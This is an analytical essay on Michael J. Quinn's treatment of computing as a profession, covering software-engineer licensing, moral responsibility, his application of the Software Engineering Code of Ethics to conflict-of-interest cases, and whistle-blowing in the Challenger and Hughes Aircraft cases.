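# Michael J. Quinn on professional responsibility and the Software Engineering Code of Ethics

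## Is computing a profession, and who is responsible if it is not?

Michael J. Quinn, a computer scientist and former dean at Seattle University, wrote *Ethics for the Information Age*, a college textbook on computer ethics. He spent two years as a software engineer at Tektronix and 24 as a computer science professor, working mainly on parallel computing, before he turned to ethics in the early 2000s, according to the publisher's page for *Ethics for the Information Age, 8th edition* (2020). By that edition, more than 125 colleges and universities used the book, according to AI and Faith's profile *Michael J. Quinn*, which also notes that he has retired as dean. Pearson published *Ethics for the information age* in 2005 and has revised it every few years since. The newest version, *Ethics for the Information Age, 9th edition* (2024), adds material on generative AI and keeps professional ethics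 as chapter 9. An international printing, the *Global Edition, 9th edition* (2025), followed in October.

Chapter 9 of Quinn's *Ethics for the Information Age* (6th ed., 2015) is about what people who design, build and run computer systems owe the public. It opens with Jacobus Lentz, inspector of population registries in the Netherlands before the Second World War. Lentz kept his records on machines leased from IBM, and he wrote with some excitement about gathering so much data on each citizen that the file would amount to a "paper human". He also designed an identity card that nobody could forge and wanted every citizen to carry it. The Dutch government refused because the idea offended democratic feeling. After Germany occupied the country in 1940, Lentz showed the card to the Germans, who thought it far better than their own, and soon everyone in the Netherlands had one.

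In January 1941 the Germans ordered all Jews to register at their local census office or face five years in prison and the loss of their property. The authorities could trace anyone who did not register, because the card scheme had just updated their information. When the Germans asked in May for an alphabetical register of the Jewish population, Lentz answered that his office had already started one. Deportation trains ran twice a week from July 1942. Of the 140,000 Jews in the country at the time of the invasion, the Germans deported 107,000, and 102,000 of those died.

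Quinn tells Lentz's story to show great technical skill without a moral compass. The story also bears on the question he takes up next, whether outside controls could replace conscience. Lentz was very good at his job and would have passed any professional exam. Only the government's refusal held him back for a while, and a state license would have done little to stop him once a new government gave its approval.

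### Accountants and programmers

Informally, a profession is work that takes a lot of education and practical experience, and in which poor decisions can seriously harm the people who depend on the practitioner. Quinn takes a stricter test from a 1996 report by Gary Ford and Norman Gibbs of Carnegie Mellon University, who list eight components of a mature profession. Candidates begin with *initial professional education*, and *accreditation* assures that the courses meet the profession's standards. *Skills development* is practical experience. *Certification* is the check on whether a candidate is ready to enter the profession, and *licensing* gives the legal right to practice. The other three are *professional development* (courses that keep a practitioner's knowledge current), a *code of ethics* and a *professional society* to which most or all practitioners belong. In a mature profession,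 people who break the code or fall behind can lose their licenses, which is why the public can trust credentialed practitioners they don't know.

Quinn uses the certified public accountant (CPA) as his example because accounting requires no graduate degree, which makes it closer to programming than medicine or law is. A candidate needs at least a bachelor's degree from an accredited college and 150 semester credit hours, including 24 in accounting, auditing, business law, finance and tax. The candidate must also work under a CPA for two years and then pass a four-part exam. Those who pass fewer than two parts must start again, and the rest have five years to pass any remaining parts. Once certified, a CPA must keep taking courses and follow the profession's code.

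Nobody needs a degree, a period working under an experienced mentor, a certificate or a license to write software or run a network for other people. Employers decide what further training their staff get. According to the sixth edition, the two largest computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society (IEEE-CS), have about 97,000 and 75,000 members. The vast majority of people in computing jobs belong to neither, and neither can bar anyone from programming. Most of the eight components exist in computing in some form, including degree courses and a code of ethics, but they are optional.

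The comparison makes accounting look slightly more restricted than it is. Quinn himself says that trainees work as accountants for two years before qualifying, so much accounting is done without the certificate. A license for software engineers likewise would not have to cover everyone who writes code.

Quinn adds that a dentist treats one patient at a time and an accountant audits one business at a time, while most programmers work in a team inside a company, under managers. Groups make the low-level technical decisions and management has final authority, so it is hard to say what any one person is responsible for.

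Quinn argues that computing lacks the controls that let the public trust a mature profession, yet people in computing can sometimes do as much harm as members of such a profession. Few of them write safety-critical code, but businesses make decisions using spreadsheets, and millions of people file their taxes with commercial software. He therefore concludes in section 9.2.3 that people in computing "must take more personal responsibility for developing their ethical decision-making skills." He means skill in applying the main ethical theories and the Software Engineering Code of Ethics, which the ACM and the IEEE-CS both endorse.

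His main evidence of the power to harm is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients and killed three of them. Older models had hardware safety features. AECL replaced some of these with software to cut costs, and reused old code containing errors that the hardware had kept from hurting anyone. One of the faults appeared only when the operator typed fast. An operator might enter X-ray by mistake, correct it to electron beam, and return the cursor to the corner of the screen within the eight seconds the machine's magnets took to move. The program checked only the cursor's position, so it missed the correction and the patient got an overdose.

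Better ethical skills probably would not have helped much with the typing fault itself, but they surely would have helped with AECL's conduct afterwards. The company told a hospital in Washington State that it knew of no similar accidents, though its own engineer had already investigated an overdose in Ontario. The US Food and Drug Administration finally forced a redesign. It declared the machine defective in February 1987 and made AECL revise its repair plan five times, until the plan included hardware interlocks. The agency acted late, after all six overdoses, but it secured the redesign by regulating the product, without licensing any programmers.

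So the inference is weaker than it looks. An advocate of regulation would cite the same two premises, weak controls and great power to harm, and they don't favor personal responsibility over a new law. Both conclusions can also be true, just as drivers should take more care at a crossing without lights and the town should still install them. Quinn would need some reason to think that regulation is unavailable or would not work to justify relying so heavily on the individual. The only support the section offers is that the ACM opposed licensing, so his argument depends on the ACM's reasons.

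### The fight over licensing

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers adopted software engineering as a discipline it would license. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, written four years later by self-described skeptics, reports that the board expected substantive improvements in how Texas trained software professionals and how they worked. The board asked the ACM and the IEEE-CS for help with the exam. The ACM convened an advisory panel, and in May 1999 its council resolved against licensing, saying it was premature and "would not be effective at addressing the problems of software quality and ...". In June 2000 the council withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE-CS because the committee had become too closely tied to promoting the license, according to a statement by John White and Barbara Simons in ACM (2002).

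Part of the objection to licensing was practical, since the only legal route was to become a Professional Engineer, which required exams in subjects like fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The deeper worry was that the public would read a license as a promise of reliable software, which nobody knew how to guarantee. The advisory panel had asked the Texas representatives why they wanted licenses, and they replied that it was to assure the public safety. But the ACM viewpoint *Not Now, Not Like This* noted that there are no building codes for programs, and no test could show that a person's programs would never endanger anyone. The Texas scheme also covered consultants but not engineers employed by the companies that make safety-critical systems, so it would have excluded the programmers at a firm like AECL.

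The panel was not unanimous. Some members thought the states would license software engineers anyway and that the ACM should help them do it well. Some hoped that starting to license engineers would itself make the field mature. The council feared that the ACM's name would give people false confidence that the safety problem was solved.

The argument from immaturity works well against the license that Texas proposed, but it does little to support Quinn's conclusion. If no exam can show that a person writes safe programs, neither can a well-trained conscience. Lawmakers did not have to leave a gap for company employees. None of these points is an argument against regulating the product. The ACM also wrote, "A field does not need licensing to be a profession," whereas Quinn considers certification and licensing central to every mature profession. Both sides agree that no one controls who enters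 computing, but they disagree on whether a profession requires such control.

Texas was the first state to license software engineers. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018), it let candidates qualify on experience alone until 2006, then for some years required them to take an exam in another branch of engineering. A software engineering exam became available in 2013, but NCEES, the council that runs US engineering exams, counted only 81 candidates in five sittings and dropped it after April 2019. IEEE-USA partly blamed the general engineering exam that candidates had to take first, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. It now points candidates to the computer engineering exam. Software engineers in the United States can still get a license, but few have a reason to. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors'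 *Texas Engineering and Land Surveying Practice Acts and Rules* (2026) still require engineers to have a license, with an exemption for employees of private businesses.

Those 81 candidates show that few people will take a hard exam their jobs don't require. They don't prove that licensing fails, because the American experiment never tested whether requiring a license of, say, the engineer who signs off a radiation machine would save lives.

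### "My boss made the final decision"

If no board is responsible for a programmer's conduct, perhaps the employer is. Quinn addresses this in section 9.6.4, at the end of his discussion of whistle-blowing, using the philosopher John Ladd's distinction between four kinds of responsibility. Role responsibility comes with assigned duties, as when a company hires a bookkeeper to pay the bills. Causal responsibility belongs to whoever made something happen, so if Joe released the virus that brought down the network, Joe is responsible for the outage. Legal responsibility is whatever the law assigns, such as a homeowner's liability for a postal carrier who slips on the driveway. All three can be exclusive. If paying the bills is the bookkeeper's job, it isn't anyone else's. Moral responsibility is different because one person's share does not cancel another's. A mother and a father, for example,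 are each responsible for their baby. Only people can bear moral responsibility, so on this view a corporation is not a moral agent, even though the law may treat it as a person.

"My boss made the final decision" fails as an excuse even when it is true, because moral responsibility does not move up the chain along with the authority to decide. Quinn's example is the Ford Pinto of the 1970s. Prototypes kept failing a mandatory collision test because the windshield popped out. Executives had ordered the engineers not to add weight or delay the launch, so the engineers chose to redirect the force of the crash down the drive train toward the gas tank. They knew this made the tank more likely to rupture, but no test covered the tank.

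Courts can assign responsibility quite differently. One of the chapter's discussion questions concerns a fraud trial in which the jury convicted the company, Hughes Aircraft, but acquitted a supervisor because he had followed orders from management. Quinn asks students whether that was just. On his own account of moral responsibility, it is hard to see how the orders could excuse the supervisor.

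The same account creates a problem for section 9.2. If a colleague's share of moral responsibility doesn't reduce an engineer's own, then a licensing board's share doesn't either, and the lack of a board can't increase it. A licensed surgeon is no less responsible for a patient than an unlicensed programmer is. "More personal responsibility" makes better sense if it means more work, because nobody screens programmers or makes them keep their skills current, so they have to check and maintain their own judgment. Read this way, the claim is weaker than it first sounds, but probably correct.

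Responsibility is harder to assign to groups. In section 8.5.5 Quinn asks who was to blame for the Therac-25 accidents. He requires that the agent's actions or inaction caused the harm, and that the agent intended it or was careless, reckless or negligent. He finds that the "team" at AECL meets both conditions. But the chapter on professional ethics says that moral responsibility must rest on people, and a team, like a corporation, is not a person. Quinn may be using "team" as shorthand for each of its members, but then he would have to show that each of them was careless, and he attributes some of the failings he lists, such as allowing the software to lack adequate documentation, to management.

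Michael McFarland, whom Quinn cites with apparent approval, goes further and holds that a team of engineers has a higher level of moral responsibility than any one of its members. He argues that people have a duty to help others in need, and that when this means making a danger public and no single engineer has the strength to do it, the group must do it together. This makes some sense, because a company can push out one engineer far more easily than twenty. But it seems to give the group a duty that none of its members has, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only people can be moral agents. Probably the best fix is to say that each engineer has a smaller duty, which is to talk to the others and try to get them to act.

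Even so, a duty that everyone shares may be one that nobody acts on, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The two parents manage because there are only two of them, and each can see whether the baby has eaten. On a project with two hundred engineers, each can honestly believe that someone closer to the problem has already raised it. Telling them all that they are fully responsible doesn't help them see whether anyone has. Role responsibility, the exclusive kind, does help. It gives a named person the job of stopping the release if the tests look wrong, though others would still have to speak up if that person failed. In building design, that person is whoever signs the plans, and the ACM's panel had that signature in mind when it asked whether anyone could be qualified to sign off a program.

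## How Quinn applies the Code to conflicts of interest

Software engineers have no license to lose, so a written code is their main guide. In the early 1990s the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society (IEEE-CS) formed a joint committee to establish software engineering as a profession. One of its task forces, chaired by Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist at East Tennessee State University, wrote the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice (the Code). In November 1997 the two societies printed version 3.0 in their magazines with a ballot for readers. Gotterbarn and Miller (2004) report in *Computer Ethics in the Undergraduate Curriculum* that most clauses got more than 90 percent approval. The ACM approved version 5.2 in November 1998 and the IEEE-CS followed in December, according to Gotterbarn (1999) in *How the New Software Engineering Code of Ethics Affects You*.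 The IEEE-CS *Code of Ethics* page still carries it in 2026.

The Code has 80 clauses under eight principles: duties to the public, duties to clients and employers, product quality, independent judgment, management, the profession, colleagues, and the engineer's own continued learning. The clauses range from very broad ones, such as 1.01 on accepting full responsibility for one's work, to ones closer to daily practice, such as 3.10 on adequate testing and debugging.

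Version 5.2 of the Code opens with the public, whereas Version 3.0 opened with the product, which was to be useful, on time, reasonably cheap and free of error. *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that the principles are now listed in the order in which engineers should consider their obligations.

In version 3.0 of the Code, which Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson (1997) published as *Software Engineering Code of Ethics*, clause 2.07 already forbade engineers to put their own interest, or that of an employer, client or user, ahead of the public's. The final Code has no such clause. The nearest is the milder 1.02, under which engineers "moderate" those interests with the public good. The drafters moved the ranking into the preamble, in a new sentence that makes concern for the health, safety and welfare of the public "primary". The ranking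 therefore governs the whole Code, but a reader who goes straight to the clauses can miss it.

### Five questions and nine principles

The preamble also contains advice for cases where clauses conflict. Quinn turns it into five questions and matches each with an ethical theory. *Who is affected?* is the utilitarian's question, since utilitarians judge an act by its benefits and harms to everyone. *Am I treating other human beings with respect?* goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never simply as means. *How will those who are least empowered be affected?* reflects John Rawls's principle that inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Quinn assigns the other two to virtue ethics, which starts from good character and the example of admirable people: *would my decision hold up to public scrutiny?* and *are my acts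 worthy of the ideal professional?*

Quinn finds the mixture unsurprising because a committee wrote the Code. The reviewers of the drafts split over ethical theory. Gotterbarn recalls that one camp trusted good character and wanted a short, inspiring text, while the other wanted exact rules, and that one reviewer asked for the number of tests that would count as adequate. The drafters eventually issued both a short version and a long one.

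The match between the questions and the theories is a little loose, since a Kantian also needs to know who is affected. A bigger problem is that the theories can disagree, and the five questions provide no way to choose between them. The preamble's sentence about public welfare being primary offers some help. Quinn reprints that sentence with the rest of the Code, but his list of questions stops just before it.

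He then sets the eight principles aside and derives nine of his own by asking which virtues members of any profession should have:

1. Be impartial.
2. Disclose information that others ought to know.
3. Respect the rights of others.
4. Treat others justly.
5. Take responsibility for your actions and inactions.
6. Take responsibility for the actions of those you supervise.
7. Maintain your integrity.
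8. Continually improve your abilities.
9. Share your knowledge, expertise, and values.

All 80 clauses reappear under these headings, and two clauses appear twice. The new order makes the Code easier to search, because someone worried about a secret can look under "disclose" without knowing whether the secret concerns a client, a product or a colleague. But it also splits the Code's opening principle, eight clauses on the public, across four headings, and none of the nine headings puts the public first.

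Quinn's method, in section 9.5 of the sixth edition, has three steps. The engineer picks the relevant principles, finds the clauses under them that apply most directly to the problem, and checks the proposed act against each clause. If the act agrees with all of these clauses, that is strong evidence that it is moral, and if it conflicts with all of them, it is safe to call it immoral. Usually the act agrees with some clauses and conflicts with others, and the engineer has to judge which matter most.

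### The professor's 10 percent

A person has a conflict of interest when a private stake could bias a judgment that others rely on. In Quinn's case "Software Recommendation", a businessman named Sam Shaw phones a university for advice on securing his company's network, and a secretary puts him through to Professor Jane Smith, an internationally known expert. She answers several questions, and when he asks which program would help him find security problems, she tells him that NetCheks got a personal computer magazine's top rating. She doesn't mention that the same magazine gave a "best buy" rating to a product with fewer features and a much lower price. She also doesn't mention that one of her former students started the company that makes NetCheks, or that she owns 10 percent of that company.

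Quinn picks three principles here: be impartial, disclose information, and share your knowledge. He finds five relevant clauses under them, two of which favor the professor, Smith. Clause 1.08 encourages engineers to volunteer their skills and contribute to public education, and clause 6.02 asks them to promote public knowledge of software engineering. Smith gave a stranger valuable free advice, which Quinn considers good.

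The other three clauses count against her. Clause 1.06 requires engineers to be fair and avoid deception, and Quinn thinks it was deceptive to name the top-rated product without mentioning the best buy. Clause 4.05 requires them to disclose conflicts of interest that they cannot reasonably avoid, and she didn't mention her shares. Clause 6.05 forbids them to promote their own interest at the expense of the profession, a client or an employer, and the cheaper product might have had every feature Shaw needed. Quinn concludes that she should have revealed her stake so that Shaw could get another opinion. She was still at fault even if Shaw was foolish to rely on free advice.

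Everything Smith told Shaw was true, which might have been a defense under version 3.0 of the Code, when the clause required engineers to be "fair and truthful". Gotterbarn reports that reviewers replaced "truthful" with "avoid deception" to cover people who deceive by leaving things out. Clause 6.05 fits less well, because Shaw had not hired Smith and was a client only in a loose sense.

Quinn's analysis omits the most obvious clause, 4.03, which requires engineers to stay objective about any software they are asked to evaluate. This is almost exactly Smith's situation. Quinn lists the clause under "Maintain your integrity", a principle he did not pick at the start, so he never reaches it. Including it would not change the verdict in this case, but in a closer one, the choice of principles could decide the outcome before anyone looked at a clause.

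Gotterbarn and Miller, two of the Code's drafters, resolve a very similar case with a single clause. A small hospital hires a consultant, Juan Rodriguez, to evaluate bids for a new records system, and he recommends the bid from Tri-Star Systems, which he secretly co-owns. They assume he sincerely thinks the bid is the best, but still find that he clearly violates clause 4.05. The hospital had a right to decide, before he took the job, whether it wanted an evaluator with a stake in the result. The same reasoning settles Smith's case. NetCheks may well be the best product for Shaw, but Shaw can't tell how far to trust Smith's recommendation without knowing about her shares.

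### Jean's week of vacation

"Consulting Opportunity" is harder, and Quinn's analysis of it has more gaps. Acme Corporation licenses software to governments and offers three levels of support. Bronze is online only, silver adds phone help, and gold adds classes at the customer's site for $20,000 a year more than silver. Jean mostly answers support calls but sometimes teaches, and he created many of Acme's course materials. In a recession, many agencies drop from gold to silver, some of his colleagues lose their jobs, and Jean, who has a family to support, fears he may be next. Maria, who works for one of those agencies in the state of East Dakota, offers him $5,000 plus expenses to teach a five-day class covering the same material as Acme's. He accepts without telling Acme, writes new materials at home on evenings and weekends, and teaches the class during a week of paid vacation.

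This time Quinn picks five principles: be impartial, take responsibility for your actions, disclose information, maintain your integrity, and continually improve your abilities. One clause comes from each:

- **2.08, accept no outside work that is detrimental to the main job.** Employers give people weekends and vacations so that they come back rested. Jean spent his working, so one could argue that he broke this clause.
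- **3.04, be qualified for the work.** He was, from his experience at Acme.
- **4.05, disclose conflicts of interest.** Jean gains if East Dakota stays off the gold plan, while Acme gains if it returns. He did not tell Acme about the job.
- **6.05, do not promote your own interest at the employer's expense.** East Dakota clearly wanted training, and if Jean had refused, it might have gone back to gold.
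- **8.04, improve your understanding of the software.** Writing a course from scratch probably did this, and made him more useful to Acme.

Quinn also offers a defense of Jean. Gold support had become too expensive for many agencies, and without training they might have stopped using Acme's software altogether, so a cheap class may have saved Acme a customer. He responds that this argument is unlikely to convince Acme's management, especially since Jean hid the offer, and that Jean may be the next person laid off if the company finds out. He concludes that Jean's actions were "wrong and unwise" and violated clauses 2.08, 4.05 and 6.05.

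Quinn's verdict seems right, but not all of his reasons are sound. Whether management would be convinced bears much more on whether Jean was unwise than on whether he was wrong. Quinn first presents the breach of clause 2.08 as arguable, then counts it as a violation. By the same reasoning, an employee who spent a vacation repainting the house would be equally at fault. The charge under 6.05 depends on what East Dakota would otherwise have done, which nobody knows, and the state had already decided that gold wasn't worth the money. Quinn also leaves out the state's taxpayers, who got a class for much less than Acme's price, although "Be impartial" is one of the principles he picked.

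Clause 4.05 counts most against Jean. He still answers East Dakota's calls on Acme's behalf, and if Maria asks him whether the state should go back to gold, he now has a private reason to advise against it. The clause also requires more of him than Quinn suggests. It allows disclosure for conflicts that an engineer "cannot reasonably" avoid, and Jean could have avoided his by saying no, whereas Smith already owned her shares when she was called. So merely telling Acme about the class would not have been enough. He needed Acme's agreement, or he should have turned the offer down. An earlier draft of the Code included a similar requirement. Version 3.0, as Gotterbarn and colleagues printed it, barred engineers from representing an interest adverse to their employer's without "specific consent", except where a higher ethical concern was at stake. Clause 2.09 of the final Code keeps the ban and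 the exception but drops the mention of consent. Quinn doesn't cite 2.09 in this case, though it seems to fit better than 2.08.

### What settles a clash of clauses

In "Antiworm", Tim Smart writes a program that spreads from PC to PC through the same security hole as a malicious worm and repairs the hole wherever it lands. He releases it anonymously. The program uses up network capacity, and system administrators fight it like any other worm. Clauses 8.01 and 8.02, on improving one's knowledge and skills, count in Tim's favor because he learned a lot. Quinn sets them aside because he considers Tim's welfare less important than the public good. That leaves three clauses. Tim violated 1.01 by hiding his identity. Under 1.08, his good cause also did harm. Clause 2.03 allows the use of other people's property only with their consent. Quinn concludes that Tim violated the Code.

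Ranking the public above Tim is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether he was wrong to release the antiworm, because the public both gained and lost from it. The rest of the case against him depends mostly on consent. If Tim had signed his name to the program, the complaint under clause 1.01 would largely disappear, but releasing it would still have been wrong because nobody had agreed to have it on their machine. Quinn bases this objection on clause 2.03, which is about clients and employers, so he has to treat every owner of a vulnerable PC as Tim's "client". He also stretches the clause in the case of a system administrator who opens an employee's files without permission and finds illegal images. Quinn derives a duty to report the images from 2.03, although the clause doesn't mention reporting and counts at least as much against the administrator's own snooping.

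In all of these cases Quinn seems to know roughly what the answer is and to find clauses that express it. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the search can turn up a consideration the engineer had missed and show two people exactly where they disagree. But the clauses come without a ranking, and a different person could pick different ones. The drafters never claimed otherwise. Gotterbarn and Miller (2009), in *The Public Is the Priority*, say that weighing obligations takes professional judgment, which engineers can learn through practice, and they refer readers who want more philosophy to Quinn's textbook.

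Gotterbarn and Miller do insist, however, that the obligation to the public takes priority in every decision, and that engineers may serve their employer only within the limits of that obligation. Quinn appears to contradict this when he writes, under "Be impartial", that the good of the general public is "equally important" to the good of one's company.

One way to reconcile the two is to give each person's good equal weight, so that the public usually wins because it includes more people. But this fails when saving a company with thousands of employees would endanger a few outsiders. Another way is to limit the Code's priority for the public to physical safety and weigh everything else equally. Gotterbarn and Miller, who helped draft the Code, reject this limit. They include all the ways software affects society, and give the example of a British child support system that built up a backlog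 of 300,000 cases.

A case from Gotterbarn and Miller's earlier paper shows where the difference would matter. George Babbage is in charge of software quality for an experimental fighter jet. Simulations showed that the plane could crash, programmers patched the fault, and the software now passes every test, but George suspects a deeper design flaw. A redesign would bring costly penalties for delay. If the company's good and the public's are equally important, his managers can weigh certain penalties against an uncertain crash and decide to fly. Under the Code, George may approve the software only with a "well-founded belief that it is safe", so those who want to fly have to show that it is safe.

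Even the drafters do not always put the public's interest above every other concern. They concede that nobody can be entirely sure that complex software is safe, and they suggest a short delay for more tests before anyone orders a redesign. The Code is probably best read as setting a minimum level of protection for the public that no benefit to the company can override, and as letting engineers weigh interests more evenly above that minimum. Quinn comes close to this reading when he adds that promoting a firm's interests at society's expense is wrong, since he does not add that the reverse is wrong too. He may have written "equally" to counter people's tendency to favor themselves and their employers, but the word is a mistake if he meant it to summarize the Code.

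### Does reading a code change anyone's decision?

All of this assumes that engineers who consult a code will decide differently from those who don't. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, while the rest read that it rested on the ACM's code of ethics and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Most of the dilemmas came from real questions on a programmers' forum and from an earlier study of business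 students.

The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 dilemmas. The result was the same when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

This is decent evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. On one question about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 28 of the 56 who did not. With 22 comparisons, a gap like that could easily be chance, but it could also be a real effect that the sample was too small to confirm. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what a code adds to a general reminder to behave well. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at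 work.

The experiment is also an indirect test of Quinn's method. McNamara and colleagues used the 2018 revision of the ACM's general code rather than the Software Engineering Code, and they didn't teach participants to search the clauses or practice on cases. The result is evidence against giving people a code without teaching them to use it, and Quinn doesn't recommend that either.

One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars cut pollution only when it detected an official test. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that infamous stories may influence developers where a code does not. If so, the accounts of Lentz and the Therac-25 in Quinn's chapter may do more good than its lists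 of clauses. But students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways that could explain the result.

Later writers have sometimes overstated this result. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) cites it as a finding that codes do not significantly affect professionals' decisions, but the experimenters only failed to detect an effect. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of people who work in software, did not test codes, but it suggests what pressures they have to counter. Of the 22 respondents who answered about putting release deadlines first, 14 reported that this interfered with ethical considerations. Those who put quality first reported significantly less interference.

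In the university's announcement of the study, Murphy-Hill still called it admirable for the ACM to keep its code up to date (NC State, 2018). The drafters would add that changing individual readers' minds was only one of their aims. Gotterbarn wanted the Code to educate managers, lawmakers and the public about what to expect from engineers. He also expected it to work as "counterpressure". An engineer whose boss wants something improper can point to a standard that the whole profession has endorsed, and clause 5.11 forbids managers to ask for it. By 1999 some companies had also written the Code into their employment contracts, which gave their engineers stronger grounds to refuse.

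That is a plausible use for a code, and the 2018 experiment could not have detected it because participants answered a questionnaire alone, with nobody pressuring them. But Gotterbarn had no measurements to support his prediction. A proper test would have a manager ask people to do something wrong and compare how many refuse with and without the Code.

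## When may or must an engineer blow the whistle?

Quinn's case studies each concern one person acting alone, but Section 9.6 of *Professional Ethics*, the sixth edition's ninth chapter, considers an engineer who sees a danger to the public and can't persuade the rest of the organization to remove it. Quinn defines a whistle-blower as someone who breaks ranks with an organization to disclose a harmful situation without authorization, after the organization has ignored or rebuffed reports through approved channels, so arguing with a boss doesn't count as whistle-blowing.

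For a test of when to take that step, Quinn turns to the philosopher Richard De George. The Ethics Centre, in *Corporate whistleblowing*, describes De George's conditions as the standard framework in business ethics. Quinn puts them as five questions:

1. Could the problem do serious and considerable harm to the public?
2. Have you told your manager?
3. Have you tried every possible channel inside the organization?
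4. Do you have documented evidence that would persuade a neutral outsider that you are right?
5. Are you reasonably sure that going public would help to prevent the harm?

An engineer who can answer yes to the first three questions has a right to blow the whistle, and one who can answer yes to all five has a duty to do so. An engineer with only the right does nothing wrong by keeping quiet.

The sixth edition of Quinn's book discusses two cases, the space shuttle Challenger and Hughes Aircraft, but not the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) case, which comes from the wider literature on engineering ethics. The publisher's contents list for the ninth edition gives only chapter titles, so it doesn't show whether Quinn has since added BART.

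### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. After a cold launch in January 1985, Boisjoly found that hot gas had blown past some of the seals, and that July he warned in a memo that a failure could cost lives. On January 27, 1986, with a low of 18°F forecast for that night, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F, the O-ring temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, then recommended the launch. The next morning the Challenger exploded 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

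Quinn writes that during the break Thiokol's four top managers "huddled away from the engineers". But according to the Rogers Commission (the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident), about ten engineers took part. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went up to the managers with photographs and a sketch of the joint, and stopped only when they saw that nobody was listening. Senior vice president Jerald Mason then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting* adds that the managers excluded the engineers from the final discussion and vote. Boisjoly therefore pressed his case inside the company harder than Quinn's version suggests.

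Quinn also writes that NASA wanted to launch before the State of the Union address so that the president could mention the mission. The Rogers Commission questioned under oath everyone who had a key role in the decision and found no evidence of outside pressure. Some NASA official may still have had the speech in mind, but the pressure described in the testimony came from NASA's own managers. One of them said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening it found itself trying to prove that they would fail.

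It is hard to say when Boisjoly became a whistle-blower. The obituary *Roger Boisjoly, Engineer Who Warned of Challenger Shuttle Disaster, Dies at 73* applies the word to the engineers whom Thiokol overruled before the launch. Quinn's definition would not yet cover them, because they had spoken only to their own managers and to NASA, on a call set up for the purpose. Boisjoly even told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer's input and then decide.

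Boisjoly began to break with Thiokol on February 14, when he testified to the Commission in closed session. The company's lawyers had advised the witnesses to answer yes or no and volunteer nothing, but Boisjoly explained what he knew. About five days later he handed a commissioner a packet of memos, as he recounts in *Post-Disaster Treatment*. Quinn treats the testimony and the memos as whistle-blowing, though the case is borderline because Boisjoly was answering an official inquiry.

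An interview on February 19, which Quinn leaves out, is a clearer case of whistle-blowing. Thiokol had ordered its engineers not to talk publicly, but Boisjoly described the teleconference to an NPR reporter on condition of anonymity, according to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026). NPR broadcast the story the next day, before his public testimony on February 25. NPR named him as a source only after his death, when his family released it from its promise, as KERA News' *Remembering Roger Boisjoly* explains. On this reading, he became a whistle-blower 22 days after the disaster.

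He had some grounds for going public before the launch, since the danger was serious and his managers knew about it, but he had not quite tried every channel. After Thiokol reversed itself, NASA's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer on the call, told Michigan Public that he still regrets not saying that there was a dissenting view. William Lucas, who directed the NASA center in charge of the boosters, testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. Lucas had the benefit of hindsight, but speaking up on that call would probably still have had a better chance of stopping the launch than a midnight call to a newspaper, with less risk to the speaker's job.

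After the disaster, the case for a duty to blow the whistle was much stronger. Seven people had died, but other crews would fly on the same boosters unless investigators understood what had gone wrong. Boisjoly had memos to support his account, and the Commission could act on them. Thiokol responded by isolating him from NASA and the redesign of the joints. He went on sick leave in July 1986, then on disability pay at 60 percent of his salary.

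### Faked tests at Hughes Aircraft

Hughes Aircraft made computer chips for fighter planes and missiles. Its government contracts required tests for resistance to heat, shock and moisture, and about 10 percent of the chips failed at least one test. Margaret Goodearl and Donald LaRue supervised the testing area, and Ruth Ibarra was an independent quality inspector. In 1986 LaRue told workers to pass chips with leaking seals. Goodearl reported several such incidents to upper management, which threatened to fire her. When she filed a harassment complaint, a manager tore it up and threw his glasses at her.

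According to *The Hughes Whistleblowing Case*, Goodearl and Ibarra then called a federal fraud hotline and agreed to look for clear evidence. LaRue had put two failed missile chips on his desk, planning to mark them as passed after Goodearl went home. The two women photocopied the records of the failed tests and put everything back. Hughes shipped the chips, and the Defense Department intercepted them and confirmed that they leaked.

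In 1992 a jury convicted Hughes of conspiring to defraud the government. In 1996, ten years after Goodearl's first complaint, the company settled the women's civil suit for $4.05 million in damages. The women received $891,000 of that, and Hughes also paid their legal fees of $450,000. In the meantime Hughes had laid Goodearl off, she and her husband had filed for bankruptcy, and Ibarra had spent a year on welfare. Goodearl's marriage eventually ended, but both women said they would blow the whistle again.

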